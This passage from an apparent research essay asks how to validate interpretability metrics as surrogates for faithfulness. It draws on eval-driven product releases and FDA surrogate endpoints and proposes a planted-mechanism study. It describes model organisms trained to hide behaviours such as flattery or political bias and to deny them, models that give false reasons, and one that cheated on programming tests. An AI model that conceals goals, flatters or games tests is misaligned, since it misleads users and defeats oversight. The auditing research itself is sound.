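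Many ground-truth models would make such estimates more precise, but only if the models were varied. The 86 InterpBench transformers are all small, and most came from the same construction process, so their curves may be more alike than those of independently trained models. The method also assumes that the new study comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but a frontier model doesn't come from a population of toy transformers or synthetic datasets. Researchers moving to a frontier model should therefore allow for at least as much variation as they find among ground-truth models.

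## What evidence would justify relying on a metric in a frontier model?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the relationship between a metric and faithfulness varies from one language model to another. The closest precedent comes from companies that build products on language models, which often run an automatic test, or eval, before releasing a change. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a better eval score is enough to justify the release.

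The paper's main example is a customer support agent. The surrogate is a language model's grades for a sample of the agent's replies. The true endpoint is the share of customers whose problems the agent solves without a human taking over or the customer getting in touch again within seven days. Measuring it takes an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives users the old or the new version. Each change to the agent is a trial, and the grades are a good surrogate if changes that raise them more also raise the share of solved problems more.

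### Correcting for noise

Companies estimate effects on the eval score and on customers from limited samples, and random errors make the relationship between them look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variance is real. For the effects on customers, the real share is 0.5. If the true R²trial is 0.6, the company will observe about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might discard a useful eval.

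To correct this, Schultzberg subtracts the error variances from the observed variances before calculating R²trial. The covariance needs no correction if the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, the corrected R²trial can be far too high. In one simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R²trial of 0.60 come out as 0.98. Interpretability researchers could introduce correlated errors by calculating a metric and faithfulness from the same prompts, because an unusual batch of prompts could raise or lower both.

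### Ship, test or reject

Under Schultzberg's rule, the company ships a change if its eval score implies at least a 90% chance that it helps customers, rejects it if that chance is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In the example, the company ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points (a version of the surrogate threshold effect) and rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes are shipped and 6% rejected under these thresholds, so even with a true R²trial of 0.6, the company avoids just a fifth of its A/B tests.

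These thresholds assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. In simulations with a 5% limit on shipping mistakes, 20% of the rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeded the limit, as did 6% of those estimated from 400. Pooling different kinds of change can also mislead. Schultzberg constructs two kinds of change that each have an R²trial of zero but give 0.81 when pooled, because one kind has better average effects on both measures.

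Once a company ships changes without A/B tests, it no longer learns whether high eval scores still mean better results for customers. Schultzberg simulated a company whose largest eval gains stopped translating into benefits partway through. After that point, 31% of the changes it shipped didn't help, although its rule for shipping changes was meant to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have shipped untested, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations.

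Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes that the media site Upworthy had tested on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The corrected R²trial was 0.023. To ship without an A/B test, a headline would have had to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change still needed a test. The measurements were fairly precise, so noise wasn't the main reason for this result. A clear headline need not attract more clicks, so the result shows that the method can reject a poor surrogate, but it is little evidence about evals in general.

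A company that can't trust its eval can run an A/B test instead. Researchers studying a frontier model have no equivalent test of faithfulness, so they have to learn how the metric relates to faithfulness in settings where they can measure both.

### A proposed validation study

The design below adapts Schultzberg's approach to faithfulness. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have carried it out.

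1. Choose one type of explanation and define faithfulness for it. For circuits, this could be the share of connections that a method classifies correctly as inside or outside the true circuit.
2. Plant known mechanisms in models of several sizes. The largest should be a copy of the frontier model.
3. At each size, compare many explanation methods with one standard method. Measure the metric and faithfulness on separate prompts.
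4. Using all sizes except the largest, correct for noise and estimate how gains in the metric relate to gains in faithfulness. Check whether the relationship differs between sizes or classes of method.
5. Publish a prediction for the largest size, and only then measure faithfulness there.
6. After adopting the metric, audit a random sample of the decisions based on it, using newly planted mechanisms.

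To plant a mechanism in a model, researchers would have to enforce it throughout training, not just train the model to give the right answers. Gupta and colleagues did this in the tiny InterpBench models, but researchers would first have to show that it works in a large model.

The explanation methods should include some that their developers optimised for the metric, and the study needs a separate line for these. Researchers should publish the prediction in advance, because once they have seen every result they can usually find a curve that fits.

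Researchers may still want a metric even if they can plant mechanisms in a copy of the frontier model and compare explanation methods there without it. Planting takes a lot of resources and covers only mechanisms that somebody thought to plant, whereas researchers can calculate a metric for an explanation of anything the model does.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers compare 100 methods with the standard one at each of three sizes. All the numbers here are invented, and gains are in percentage points. At every size, they find these variances:

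| | Observed variance | Variance due to noise | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in metric | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Gain in faithfulness | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The covariance between the two gains is 16.

- R²trial without the correction = 16² / (20 × 30) = 0.43
- R²trial with the correction = 16² / (16 × 25) = 0.64
- slope = 16 / 16 = 1
- variance around the line = 25 × (1 − 0.64) = 9, so the standard deviation is 3

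Each extra point on the metric therefore goes with one extra point of faithfulness. But the lines for the three sizes have different heights:

| Parameters | Predicted gain in faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | gain in metric |
| 10 billion | gain in metric − 1 |
| 100 billion | gain in metric − 2 |

Perhaps larger models have more backup mechanisms, which the new methods tend to miss. If the trend continues, the line for a model with 1 trillion parameters will be the gain in the metric minus 3. The researchers publish this prediction, make another 100 comparisons at that size and find minus 3.4. Measurement error and scatter could easily explain the 0.4 difference, so they keep the metric and use the measured line. If they had found minus 10, they would have had no basis to trust the metric in even larger models.

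They accept a 10% risk that a method they adopt is no more faithful than the standard one. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the predicted gain in faithfulness must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 1.28 × 3 = 3.84. The metric must therefore rise by at least 3.4 + 3.84 = 7.24. By the same reasoning, they reject any method whose gain in the metric is below 3.4 − 3.84 = −0.44. They test methods with gains in between on more planted mechanisms.

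A new method that raises the metric by 8 has a predicted faithfulness gain of 4.6 and a 6% risk of not improving faithfulness, so the researchers adopt it. A method that raises the metric by 5 has a 30% risk and needs more testing. Researchers who had studied only the 1-billion-parameter models would have accepted any method that raised the metric by more than 3.84. In the largest model, a method just above that threshold would have a 44% risk of not improving faithfulness.

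The calculation assumes that the fitted line is exact and that researchers measure each new method's score precisely, which they can do by running a low-compute metric on many prompts. Uncertainty about the line would raise the threshold for adoption.

Audits can help correct predictions as well as reveal failures. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of observed patient outcomes to correct the bias in an AI model's predictions. Similarly, if the line predicts an average gain in faithfulness of 6 points for all adopted methods, but a random sample of them gains on average 2 points less than predicted when audited, the corrected average is 4 points. This correction applies to planted mechanisms like those in the audit, and the bias could be different for natural ones.

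### Can researchers measure the endpoint in a large model?

Researchers can score investigations of fairly large models against a known answer by planting the behaviour themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. They varied the training to produce 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each one, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

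With ordinary questioning alone, the agent's guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another language model write varied passages for the target to continue, raising the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes made a big difference. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without.

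This is good evidence that researchers can repeat such experiments at scale, which a trial-level analysis requires. But the known answer in AuditBench is a behaviour rather than a mechanism.

Some experiments come closer by training models to follow a known decision rule. The models in *Pando* (2026) use such a rule to make yes-or-no decisions, and some also learn to give false reasons for them. Those models give misleading answers when questioned, so researchers can test whether a tool that looks inside them reveals anything more.

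*How to train your model organism* (2026) runs nine tools on 80 rules of this kind, each planted under two training conditions. For each tool, one language model sees ten decisions and the tool's output, then infers a rule. A second model uses the inferred rule to predict 90 other decisions. Nine tools and 160 planted rules give 1,440 results, close to the structure the proposed study needs. Researchers would still have to add a faithfulness metric, larger models and an endpoint that covers the model's steps as well as its decisions.

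### Are planted mechanisms like natural ones?

A metric could work on planted mechanisms only because they are unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, while natural problems may be more spread out.

Their own results show that a difference in training can reverse the average effect of tools that use a model's internals. On models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it and then had relatively mild training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confessing was stronger, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points, although the base model and the behaviours were the same. Natural mechanisms could differ from planted ones by much more than these models differed from each other.

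Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, warns of a "huge risk" that researchers will develop techniques that work only on planted problems. He suggests also testing on natural problems discovered after release, such as the excessive flattery of a GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. These tests would be more realistic, but the known answer would still be a behaviour rather than the mechanism that produced it.

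The proposed study could answer part of the objection by planting each mechanism in several ways, some more natural than others. *How to train your model organism* includes measures of how natural a planted model is. If the line relating the metric to faithfulness shifts as the planting becomes more natural, researchers should expect it to shift further for mechanisms that nobody planted. If it doesn't shift, they have some reason to apply it to those mechanisms, though they can't check that it holds there.

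The labor needed to plant mechanisms is another obstacle. Marks estimated in 2025 that building one elaborate model with a hidden objective had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that building another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. The proposed study would need many planted mechanisms, so most would have to be much simpler.

### Provisional approval

The FDA lets companies use some surrogates before the evidence is complete. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a *validated* surrogate has strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit, and the agency accepts it as evidence of that benefit. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. It can support accelerated approval of drugs for serious diseases, but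 the company must then run trials to confirm that patients benefit.

The record of accelerated drug approval is mixed. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an analysis of accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 in which half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. But in 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require that these trials be under way at the time of approval. Delay can itself be a warning, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that trials of the most beneficial cancer drugs tended to finish soonest.

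A threshold also has to be enforced to be useful. Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which patients lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. In trials, it reached less than 1%. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2016 anyway, and the company did not produce confirmatory data by the deadline.

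By the FDA's standards, a metric that passed the proposed study would be at most "reasonably likely" to track faithfulness for natural mechanisms. Developers could still use it provisionally, provided they started the audits first and set a date for dropping it if the audits were late. However, a confirmatory trial measures the true endpoint in the patients the drug is meant to treat, whereas an audit with planted mechanisms doesn't measure faithfulness for natural ones, so a metric could remain provisional indefinitely.

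### Reporting the evidence

Readers can judge a surrogate only if researchers admit that they are using one. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite an analysis in which only 37 of 109 reports of trials with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity. Their checklist adapts nine items from an existing standard and adds two. Among other things, it asks authors to:

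- name the outcome that the surrogate replaces
- give the evidence for the surrogate in this disease, population and type of treatment, or say that there is none
- state whether they chose the sample size to detect the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a benefit
- discuss whether the trial could have missed harms
- describe any plans to verify the result on the true endpoint.

Interpretability researchers could adopt most of this with little extra work. In a paper on a new sparse autoencoder, they might state that their main outcome is reconstruction error, which they use as a surrogate for whether the autoencoder finds the features the model uses. They could add that the evidence linking the two comes from synthetic data, and that nobody has checked the relationship in the model under study.

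### Should a metric guide the research?

Marks argues that researchers should judge auditing tools by how much they raise an AI agent's success on a standard set of test models. Alignment researchers mostly lack the kind of trusted number that people who design model architectures use to tell whether their work is succeeding, and Marks thinks this leaves the field too dependent on the opinions of a few prominent people.

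The researcher Richard Ngo objects in the comments that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be scored against old ones. Ngo argues that predicting which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agrees about bad metrics but defends this one, adding that solving a problem nobody else can is a great way to show that an insight is real.

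Later evidence supports some caution about the metric. Marks had pointed to an experiment in which interpretability tools were among those that helped an agent most, but it used only one model with a planted behavior. In AuditBench, which Marks co-wrote, the best tools across 56 models did not use the models' internals. This result supports Marks's earlier call for more test models.

AuditBench also had to rely on a surrogate when developing its tools, because running the full agent for every design decision was impractical. It used quick checks of whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on these checks but didn't help the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, sparse autoencoders found features related to programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

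A validation study would address Ngo's worry about bad metrics, because a misleading metric should correlate weakly or negatively with faithfulness. The worry about concepts is harder to address, because researchers can plant only the kinds of mechanism they already know how to describe. If frontier models don't work through circuits of separate components, a circuit score could be perfectly accurate in every planted model and still be meaningless in a natural one.
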